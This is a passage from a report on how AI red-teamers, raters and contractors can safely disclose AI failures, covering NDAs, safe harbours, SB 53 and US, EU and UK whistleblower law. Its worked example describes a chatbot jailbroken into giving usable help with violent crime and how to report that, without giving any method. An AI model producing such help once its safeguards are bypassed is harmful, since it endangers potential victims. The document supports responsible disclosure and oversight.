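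Companies have a better objection to publishing failure rates, which is that people misread them. A red-teamer who breaks a chatbot in a quarter of attempts has not measured how often it fails ordinary users. A company that counts every minor request for guidance from its driverless cars will look worse than one that counts only emergencies. The remedy is to publish the counting method with the figures. Competitors might learn something from the figures about how mature the product is, but once people are riding in the cars, their need for the information outweighs the company's interest in secrecy.

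Working conditions appear in the table because confidentiality clauses often cover them. A rater who says the time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 doesn't reveal an attack, a user's secrets or a training method. A client could still ask the rater to leave out the name of an unreleased product.

Companies would probably most like to hide how management responded, and this is often the most useful information for the public. It is also easy to get wrong, since a tester may not know that another team was already working on the repair. CERT/CC deals with this by inviting vendors to comment and publishing what they say, even when they disagree with its assessment. An overseer who goes public could likewise ask the company for a reply and report it fairly.

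### A worked example

Suppose a red-teamer employed by a vendor is testing a chatbot that is already on sale. In 9 of 40 attempts, the chatbot gives usable help with a serious violent crime.

The same day, the tester sends the developer the full conversations, the model version and the number of attempts through the developer's secure channel. The vendor's managers need to know that there is an urgent report, but not to see the method. The tester asks for written confirmation that the developer has received the report, and keeps no copy at home. If the attack might work on other companies' models, the developer should warn those companies. The developer should also have a specialist judge the answers, because a red-teamer may know little about the crime and could mistake confident nonsense for real help.

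The tester can also go to an authority at once, since the model is already available and the harm could be severe. The first message needs only the name of the product, the general kind of crime and the date of the report. The tester can send the conversations once the authority has a safe way to receive them.

The public hears nothing for the first six weeks, unless there is evidence that people are already using the weakness. Even a short announcement carries some risk. Knowing that a phone's software has a flaw is not enough for most people to find it, but anyone with an account can try to talk a chatbot into something, and knowing which crime to ask about gives them a head start.

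If the developer repairs the fault, the tester can then say that the chatbot gave usable help with serious violent crime in 9 of 40 deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. They can also say when they reported the fault and how long the repair took. They should leave out the exact crime, the wording of the prompts, and the disguise or line of argument that worked.

If six weeks pass without a repair, the tester can say that too, and include any explanation the company gives. The tester should still not publish the method. Project Zero would publish the technical details of an unrepaired flaw at its deadline, but those details can help people defending software, who may be able to switch off the vulnerable part or block the attack. Knowing which prompt a criminal used would not help the possible victims of a violent crime protect themselves, so publishing it would mostly help criminals.

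If the model were still unreleased, a public warning could wait until release, because only people inside the company and its testers could use it. LawAI discusses a similar case, in which tests show that a model can help make biological weapons and the company decides to release it anyway. It argues that an employee who reports this to the government should be protected even if the company has broken no law. After the release, the public would have a strong interest in learning that the company had known about the danger, and the tester could say so without revealing anything about the weapon.

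Many red-teamers could not safely make even these limited public statements under the NDAs they have signed.

### Safe harbours for testing AI

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who meet certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people or close their accounts if they test the companies' models in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. The paper objected to letting a company alone decide what counts as good faith, which it said Meta and Anthropic then did.

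The second promise matters because a researcher without an account cannot test anything. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which summarizes the same study of seven leading developers, reports that companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

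By late 2026 they had got part of what they wanted. In January, HackerOne (2026), a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. It covers unexpected outputs and ways around safeguards, which older promises about software security might not cover. According to HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide by itself that a researcher acted in bad faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. But companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne switches on its older one by default for every new programme.

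The EU code goes further because it protects publication as well as testing. Developers that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who meet its conditions. For example, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to make threats. A company may delay publication beyond the 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when the findings would materially increase a systemic risk. That exception makes sense for details of how an attack works, but a company might stretch it to cover the fact that the attack exists. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, which gives developers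 more reason to take the code seriously.

Protection in the United States is patchier. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop, but companies can still sue them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that copyright law probably still forbids researchers from breaking digital locks for AI research unrelated to security. Such research could include a study of whether a model is biased.

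*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review by the research-advocacy project Disclose.io, looked at measures in seven states, four of them already law. None has a safe harbour for people who use an advanced model in authorised security testing. Connecticut comes closest by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes authorised tests, but it does not bar developers from treating a tester's requests as misuse.

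All of this helps outsiders much more than it helps most overseers. A staff red-teamer or a rater already has permission to test the model and lacks only permission to talk about it. HackerOne's safe harbour does not release anyone from an employment contract, and the EU code's promise against retaliation covers independent external evaluators, not a developer's own staff or its suppliers' raters. Those workers have to rely mainly on whistleblower and labour law for protection when they speak.

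## Checking the law in the United States

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees, only separate federal laws for particular industries and subjects. Railway and food-processing workers can report safety violations under federal statutes, and a programme for the car industry can pay people who report defects. AI has no such statute yet. The First Amendment is little help because it restrains the government, not private employers. State laws and judge-made rules offer some protection. The judge-made rules usually stop an employer from firing someone for a reason that violates a clear public policy, but LawAI points out that even lawyers often find it hard to predict whether one will apply.

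Few of these laws protect people who speak to the public, though federal employees have some protection. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that cuts to patrols had made a parkway more dangerous. She was fired the next year and won her job back in 2011. Connecticut lets private employees sue if their employer punishes them for speaking about matters of public concern, provided they haven't substantially interfered with the work. But most AI overseers work for private companies outside Connecticut.

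Anyone who hopes to rely on a law should check whether it covers people with their kind of contract, the information they want to disclose and the person they want to tell. If the law doesn't cover all three, it usually gives no protection. They should also check what they could recover if the employer punished them anyway.

### Talking about working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 comes closest to giving private-sector employees a right to speak publicly. It lets them act together to improve their pay and working conditions, with or without a union, and this can include talking to a reporter. The Act probably protected the Google raters who complained about shrinking time limits, if they spoke for colleagues as well as themselves. A purely personal grievance has much less protection, so it would help a rater to discuss the problem with co-workers first.

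The act excludes independent contractors, which rules out most platform workers unless they can show that the platform has misclassified them. It also excludes supervisors, such as a red-team leader who can hire and discipline people.

Criticising the product is riskier. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court held in 1953 that the station could fire them for disloyalty. Linking the criticism to working conditions helps, but it may not be enough. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis who wanted paid sick leave put up posters warning customers that sick employees might have made their lunch. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, sided with the workers, but in 2017 the federal appeals court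 for the region upheld the firing of six of them.

That court's region includes Arkansas, where the evaluator who saw the ginkgo answer lives. The evaluator and some colleagues could fairly safely tell a reporter that they need more time to check medical answers. Their legal protection would be much weaker if they told patients not to trust the chatbot, although that warning would be more useful to patients.

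An employee who is fired for protected speech has six months to file a charge with the board. Filing is free, and the board can order the employer to rehire the person and pay lost wages, but it cannot award punitive damages. In 2023 the board ruled that employers may not offer ordinary employees severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. The board's majority tends to change with the presidency, so anyone relying on that ruling should check that it still stands.

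California separately forbids employers from making employees keep quiet about working conditions, though it lets companies protect trade secrets. A 2016 lawsuit over Google's broad confidentiality rules relied partly on this law. Google settled the case in 2023 for $27 million.

### Trade secrets, investors and federal contracts

Many American contracts include a notice about reporting suspected violations in confidence to officials and lawyers. The notice comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gives immunity for such reports to any individual, including a self-employed platform worker. A lawyer is therefore a sensible first person to tell, particularly for someone who isn't sure that the company has broken the law.

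The immunity is a defence to claims under trade secrets law, but it doesn't stop the company from firing the person. It may not stop the company from suing either. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts allowed an insurer to proceed with its case against an employee who had taken documents, because the employee had not yet proved that the immunity applied.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has a stronger rule against confidentiality agreements. Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, and it specifically covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An AI company might commit such a violation by telling investors that its model had passed a safety test when it had failed. Lawyers for OpenAI employees cited the rule in 2024 when they complained to the SEC about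 the company's agreements.

People who report to the SEC can also receive 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). But awards fell to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the SEC now puts less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17. The rule remains in force, and a later administration could still act on securities fraud that happens now.

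Another law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. At first, a narrow definition of who was covered excluded many workers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and four years later the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors. A rater several firms away from Google might therefore be able to use it, but only to report something like a fraud on investors, not a wrong answer about ginkgo.

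Overseers who work on federal contracts may have better protection. A 2013 law covers employees of contractors and subcontractors who report violations of law or serious dangers to public health or safety. A vendor's red-teamer who tests a chatbot for a federal agency could therefore have more protection than a colleague who tests the commercial version. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026, a Senate bill, is meant to strengthen the rules for federal contractors. Newsroom America reported that the bill was on the House's floor list for 30 November, but a listing does not mean that the House voted on it. The bill would do little for contractors whose work has no federal funding.

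### California's general whistleblower law

Many of the companies that build the most advanced models have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of any law or regulation to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the violation occurred, so they are protected even if they are wrong.

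Section 1102.5 covers employees but not independent contractors. It may protect workers placed by a staffing firm, because the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) extends the word "employer" to some companies that use other firms' workers. The definition it borrows mostly covers work done at the client's premises, so it might help a tester whom an agency sends to an AI company's office in San Francisco, but it probably wouldn't help a rater working from home.

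The section also has an exception for trade secrets, which lets a company enforce its rules on them and discipline employees who break those rules. An employee who sends a regulator a whole evaluation report, when a short description would do, gives the company an excuse to punish them.

The biggest gap in whistleblower protection is that the reported conduct must be illegal. Releasing a model with a known danger is often legal, and California passed SB 53 partly to address this.

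### SB 53

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though others have probably met them since.

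The law's main protection is for a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (reproduced by FindLaw). Because critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights, the definition might cover everyone who works on information security, but a court could also limit it to the few people who work on catastrophic risks. A staff red-teamer who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons almost certainly qualifies, while one who tests whether it produces racist jokes may not.

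Contractors don't qualify. An earlier version of the bill included them, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their removal among changes made to satisfy opponents. LawAI suggests that someone who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee, but that argument would be hard to rely on when deciding whether to report something next week.

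A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about because the model escapes the control of its developer or user, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

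These conditions exclude many reports. If the violent crime in the earlier worked example were a mass shooting, this part of the law would not cover the tester's report, because a human would commit the crime and no listed weapon is involved. It probably would not cover a report about a model that gave hundreds of people dangerous medical advice either, since the deaths would happen separately. Even with a listed weapon, the tester would have to estimate how many people might die. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to be enough, and worries that the uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

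Employees may find it easier to report that the company has broken SB 53's other rules. Frontier developers must publish safety information about new models, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The largest ones must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking these rules violates state law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5, whether or not they are "covered". A junior engineer who reports that the company skipped a test it had publicly promised has a stronger case than one who tries to prove that the model could kill more than 50 people.

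A covered employee can take either kind of report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The full list, which Counsel Stack publishes, includes no journalists, outside evaluators or members of the public. It is uncertain whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". The Attorney General can receive a warning about a catastrophic risk, but LawAI finds no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and governor a yearly report containing only anonymous, combined information about these disclosures. The disclosures themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

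SB 53 also bars contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports. A covered red-teamer who has signed an NDA can therefore still report to the Attorney General, but the NDA can still bar them from talking to a newspaper.

The largest developers must provide an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company has to send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This should make it harder for a middle manager to bury a warning. However, the employee may not stay anonymous. If only four people ran a test, the company can probably guess which of them complained about it, and the law doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to find out.

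SB 53 also sets oddly different standards for using the channel and for protection against retaliation. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but protection requires "reasonable cause" to believe the report. Someone who acts on an honest but poorly founded fear could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

### Other states

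New York's general whistleblower law is better for many overseers. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers former employees and individual independent contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as suspected violations of law. LawAI says that a serious risk to one person can be enough. The worker can tell a supervisor or a public body, but must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, or where the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue.

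Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a similar danger. Arkansas's whistleblower statute covers only public employees. The evaluator who found the ginkgo answer would have to rely mostly on federal law and on judges' willingness to recognise a public policy against the firing.

Some states also limit NDAs directly, and these laws can protect speech to reporters because they don't restrict who may hear it. Washington's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, voids agreements that stop employees or independent contractors from discussing conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation or underpayment. It also covers conduct that violates a clear mandate of public policy, but that may not include releasing a dangerous chatbot. California has a similar law for harassment, discrimination and other unlawful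 acts in the workplace. Such laws could let a moderator speak much more confidently about an abusive manager than about the content the company leaves online.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law. More importantly, it would also protect those who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal a company's most advanced technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

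The danger test comes from the law for federal employees. In Chambers's case, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A red-teamer who gets usable weapons instructions from a public chatbot could probably meet that test, but an engineer who fears that the company's models will become uncontrollable in ten years probably couldn't. Bullock and Arnold likewise expect that the bill would not cover highly speculative fears.

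Gitau and colleagues want to remove the words about a failure to respond appropriately. No other federal whistleblower law has them, and they would make a worker prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the worker had no protection. This objection is convincing. A red-teamer who has just found a problem can't yet know how the company will respond. It can be fair to ask someone to wait for that response before telling the public, but there is little reason to require it before a confidential report to a regulator.

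A contract could not waive the bill's protections, so a company could not enforce an NDA against a protected report. Gitau and colleagues would also, like the SEC's rule, forbid companies from discouraging such reports. Unenforceable clauses can still deter people from reporting, and a ban could reduce that effect.

The bill would let a worker who wins get the job back, with double back pay, interest and damages. Gitau and colleagues say courts haven't settled whether such awards include unvested shares, so a researcher couldn't be sure of recovering equity. A rater's award would be small. Someone who earned $15 an hour full time and was out of work for six months would have lost $15,600, so double back pay would come to $31,200. Few lawyers would take that case unless the company also had to pay their fees, as the bill provides.

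In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. It also says the amendment adds contractors, although the original bill already covered independent contractors.

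*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the same month, is harder to interpret. Its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes protection for people who report violations of federal AI law. But the draft's text also refers to disclosures covered by the law for federal employees, which include reports of substantial and specific dangers. A worker could argue that the draft therefore protects warnings about legal but dangerous conduct. A company would answer that Congress meant to protect only reports of violations, and the sponsors' summary would support that reading. Congress could settle the point by writing protection for reports of substantial and specific dangers into the bill.

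The draft also gives workers in the contractor chain weak protection. It defines the employer as whoever pays the worker, and it protects internal reports only if they go to someone at that employer. A rater who works for a GlobalLogic subcontractor could be protected for warning a manager there, but might not be for writing directly to Google's safety team, even though only Google can fix the model. If Google asked the subcontractor to remove the rater, Google could argue that it was never the employer. Gitau and colleagues' proposal for Grassley's bill would also work here. They would extend the ban on retaliation to any company whose contract lets it influence the person's work.

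The draft could even take protection away. For three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California's and New York's general whistleblower laws would survive, but companies could argue that the draft overrides SB 53's protections for covered employees. It might then replace those employees' clear right to report catastrophic risks with an uncertain one.

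None of these proposals would protect a person who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues want Grassley's bill to cover public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. European law already uses a similar test.

None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows no progress on Grassley's original bill since its introduction. Congress had not settled the defence bill by the autumn, when the Center for American Progress was still urging it to add other AI provisions in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The Great American AI Act had not been formally introduced when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) came out on 5 June, and Sayidali and colleagues still called it a draft in August. Overseers who speak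 now should not count on any of these protections.

### When finding faults is the job

A company that fires a red-teamer for reporting a fault may argue that the report was part of the job rather than whistleblowing, and that it fired the person for some other reason. If courts accept this argument, the people who know most about a danger will have less protection than other employees who report it.

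In 1984 two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the law protected nuclear inspectors' internal safety complaints. The court for the western states ruled in favour of an inspector who had lost his job after raising safety problems at a nuclear construction site, recognising that inspectors can't do their work properly if the employer may fire them for being too thorough. The other court rejected an inspector's claim because he had complained only inside the company. Congress resolved the disagreement in 1992 by protecting internal complaints in the nuclear industry.

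California's section 1102.5 protects a report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". SB 53's section on covered employees lacks this wording, and a company could argue that the legislature left it out on purpose. That argument ought to fail, because SB 53 defines covered employees by their responsibility for safety risks. If reports made as part of the job didn't count, the section would protect almost nobody. Until a court confirms this, a red-teamer who can name the law that was broken should do so in the report and rely on section 1102.5 as well.

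The Great American AI Act draft doesn't mention job duties either. The federal employees' law it refers to places an extra burden of proof on people whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing, and companies might try to apply that burden to red-teamers. Copying one sentence from California's law would prevent this dispute.

Reports outside the normal routine are easier to defend as whistleblowing. A tester might enter the fault in the usual database and then write separately to a senior manager, explaining that the release would endanger people or break a particular rule. The separate message also makes it harder for the company to claim that nobody understood the warning.

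### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely say that they fired someone for reporting a danger. They cite poor performance, a reorganisation or misconduct, and sometimes that is the real reason. The company holds most of the evidence, including messages among the managers who made the decision.

California makes this easier for employees, who need to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that this standard applies to section 1102.5. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. SB 53 uses the same standard. A separate California law, available on LegiPlex, presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of certain protected activity, though the employer can rebut the presumption. An employer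 could avoid the presumption by waiting more than 90 days, but it would have to keep working with the person during that time.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies the allegation.

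The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI retaliated. A person can raise a valid concern and also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a real complaint as an excuse to remove a critic. It would help to know when the colleague complained, whether the people who decided to fire her knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct. She would also have to show that the law covered what she said. A concern about child safety isn't necessarily a report of illegal conduct, and it would rarely meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. So the law might give her no remedy even if OpenAI fired her for speaking up.

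A rater may have even less evidence of retaliation. A staffing firm doesn't have to give a reason when it stops sending tasks, and the amount of work on these projects varies anyway. The rater could ask the firm whether colleagues with similar scores were still getting tasks, but it is unlikely to say. It helps to keep a private record of when a report was made, who received it and what happened afterwards, without copying prompts, user data or other confidential material. A lawyer can advise on what else is safe to keep.

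The penalties may not deter a large company. California's civil penalty under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. A lawsuit could hurt the company much more through damages and bad publicity, but only if the worker can afford to sue and their contract doesn't require private arbitration.

### Who can speak to whom

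The table applies these laws to three people who each know of a serious danger from a chatbot already on sale. The red-teamer is an employee of a frontier developer in California, the rater is an employee of a supplier in Arkansas, and the platform worker is self-employed in New York. The answers could change if any of them worked in another state.

| Speaker | To a manager | To an agency | To a reporter |
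|---|---|---|---|
| Employed red-teamer, California | Yes, about a suspected violation of law; also about a catastrophic risk, if a "covered employee" | Yes, on the same subjects; catastrophic risks go to the Attorney General or a federal authority | About working conditions, together with colleagues; no clear protection for revealing the danger |
| Supplier's rater, Arkansas | About working conditions, together with colleagues; otherwise little, especially if the manager works for the developer | Immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to report a suspected violation; protection from firing mainly for special subjects such as fraud on investors or dangers under a federal contract | About working conditions, together with colleagues; criticism of the chatbot is risky |
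| Self-employed platform worker, New York | Yes, about a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger, though the platform may dispute that it is the employer | Yes, on the same subjects, usually after trying to tell the company first | Almost none; the platform may close the account, and the confidentiality clause still applies |

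## Checking the law in Europe, Britain and the countries where raters work

In the European Union, someone who takes a warning to a newspaper can have the same legal protection as someone who takes it to a regulator. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets the conditions. Member states had to write its minimum standards into their own laws by December 2021 and may add further protection, so an overseer in Dublin relies in practice on Irish law.

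### The EU's test for going public

The directive covers many people American laws leave out, including the self-employed, volunteers, job applicants, former workers and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. They can report wrongdoing at an organisation they deal with through their work, as well as at the one that pays them, so a rater at an outsourcing firm can report the developer.

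The information must concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed areas, such as product safety, transport safety, public health, consumer protection or privacy. Conduct that is technically lawful can still count if it defeats the purpose of the rules. A person who turns out to be wrong is still protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Pay and working hours are not on the list, so a rater who complains about shrinking time limits must rely on national labour law.

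Under the directive, people must usually report to an authority before going to the press. It encourages them to report inside the company first if that is safe and likely to work, but they may go straight to the authority. Companies and authorities must both acknowledge a report within seven days. A company must explain within another three months what it has done or plans to do. An authority must respond within three months, or six in justified cases. If the authority takes no appropriate action in that time, the person may go public.

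Reporting only to the company does not open this route, however long the company ignores the report. Someone who waits for the company's deadline to pass before going to an authority could spend more than six months on the two steps, or more than nine if the authority needs extra time. Reporting to both at once would save three months. The directive doesn't define "appropriate action", so a regulator that has opened an investigation may have done enough even if the chatbot still gives the same dangerous answer.

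People can skip these steps if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. They can also skip them if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence. Fear of a manager is not enough if the person could safely report to an authority.

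Three months is about twice the six weeks that software security practice suggests. That may be reasonable when an authority has to investigate a company's records, but it is a long time to leave a chatbot giving advice that could kill someone. Whether an overseer can speak publicly sooner therefore depends largely on how broadly courts interpret the exception for danger.

An NDA cannot stop a disclosure that meets the test. The person has not broken any duty of secrecy, even about trade secrets, if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The requirement of necessity limits what they can publish. For example, a red-teamer does not need to publish the prompts that produced dangerous outputs to reveal that a developer ignored those outputs. The directive also leaves the rules on classified information in place, so an engineer could not use it to publish the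 details of a secret military contract.

Workers cannot sign these rights away, even by agreeing in advance to arbitration. If a company fires someone after a protected disclosure, the court presumes retaliation and the company must prove it had a proper reason. The ban on retaliation also covers blacklisting and ending a contract for services early, which could help a platform worker who loses an account.

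### Breaches of the AI Act

Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains that the directive's protection against retaliation covers reports of AI Act violations only from 2 August 2026. Before then, an overseer had to show that an AI failure also broke rules in an area such as product safety or personal data.

In July the EU amended the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the amendment did not move the general starting date. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August.

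However, the amendment postponed many of the duties that an overseer might report a company for breaking. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. A tester who finds that a recruitment tool is unreliable cannot yet report a breach of these rules, though data protection law might help.

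Under the duties that already apply, chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A red-teamer whose employer ignores evidence that its model can help someone build a biological weapon could plausibly report a violation. The evaluator who saw the ginkgo answer probably couldn't, because one piece of bad medical advice does not in itself break the act.

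The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models, has accepted reports online since November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, and this should include raters who work for the developer's suppliers. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

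The directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, so a person can also go to the press in some cases if the AI Office doesn't act. A person who reports anonymously keeps their protection if the company later identifies them. They may then have to prove that the report was theirs, so it helps to keep the confirmation safe.

### British law

Britain left the EU before the directive's deadline and has an older law, which Parliament added to the *Employment Rights Act 1996* in 1998. It protects workers who disclose a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, environmental damage, or a danger to anyone's health or safety anywhere in the world. This suits AI failures better than California's SB 53 does. The evaluator would only need to believe reasonably that disclosing the ginkgo answer was in the public interest and tended to show that someone was likely to be in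 danger. It would not matter whether the answer broke a rule or could kill more than 50 people.

A worker who takes that information to the press is protected only if they reasonably believe it is substantially true and do not act for personal gain, so selling the story could lose them that protection. Normally, they must also have told the employer or a designated regulator first, or reasonably expect the employer to punish them for doing so. If no regulator is designated for the subject, a reasonable belief that the employer would hide or destroy evidence also meets this requirement. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", the worker does not have to meet it, but the conditions about truth and personal gain still apply.

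In Britain, a worker who has warned their employer may therefore be protected if they then go to the press, and the law sets no waiting period. But going public must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, even when the failure is exceptionally serious. An employment tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the failure was, whether it was continuing and how the employer responded to any earlier warning. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else. This may count against suppliers' raters, because their employer has usually promised the developer secrecy.

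Because the test is flexible, a tribunal can treat a minor error differently from help with a weapon. But a worker may not learn whether the disclosure was reasonable until after losing the job.

Any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism therefore cannot stop a researcher in London from revealing a serious danger in a way that meets the test. It might still apply to a researcher who only calls a military contract immoral, because the law protects disclosures of information, not opinions.

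The largest gap is in who counts as a "worker". The term covers employees, most agency staff and many people who personally carry out work for a business that is not their client. It also covers some contractors who work away from the company's premises, even if they are allowed to send a substitute, which could help a rater who works from home. A self-employed tester with several clients is probably outside the definition, and so is a volunteer, although the EU directive covers volunteers. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, note that some of the people best placed to notice AI risks lack protection because they are volunteers.

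Courts have begun to broaden the British definition by applying human rights principles, but the lawyer Charles Pigott argues that it needs wider reform. The whistleblowing charity Protect reports that a government review heard similar calls to cover gig workers and contractors. In April 2026 the business minister Kate Dearden promised a consultation on the whistleblowing rules for that summer, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026). A separate consultation on employment status runs until 8 January 2027, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

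### The plan to restrict NDAs

On 24 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced new limits on NDAs. *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that from January victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. New NDAs between workers and employers will also be void where they would silence someone who experiences or sees harassment at work.

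The change for workers brings forward part of the Employment Rights Act 2025. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the act also covers discrimination and the employer's response to a complaint, but not agreements that people have already signed. Freelancers aren't covered yet either. The House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee had warned that the ban left out some of the people most at risk, and the government now promises to set out next steps for them in 2027.

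Under these rules, a moderator who signs an NDA next year could tell a newspaper that a manager had harassed a colleague, but a red-teamer who saw the company release a dangerous model would gain no new freedom to speak about it.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who still cannot discuss her own memoir, asked for much more in that year's Orwell lecture in London. She called for a retrospective ban on NDAs and said people inside AI companies need to be able to sound the alarm. *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, quotes her as saying, "The people who know are on the inside."

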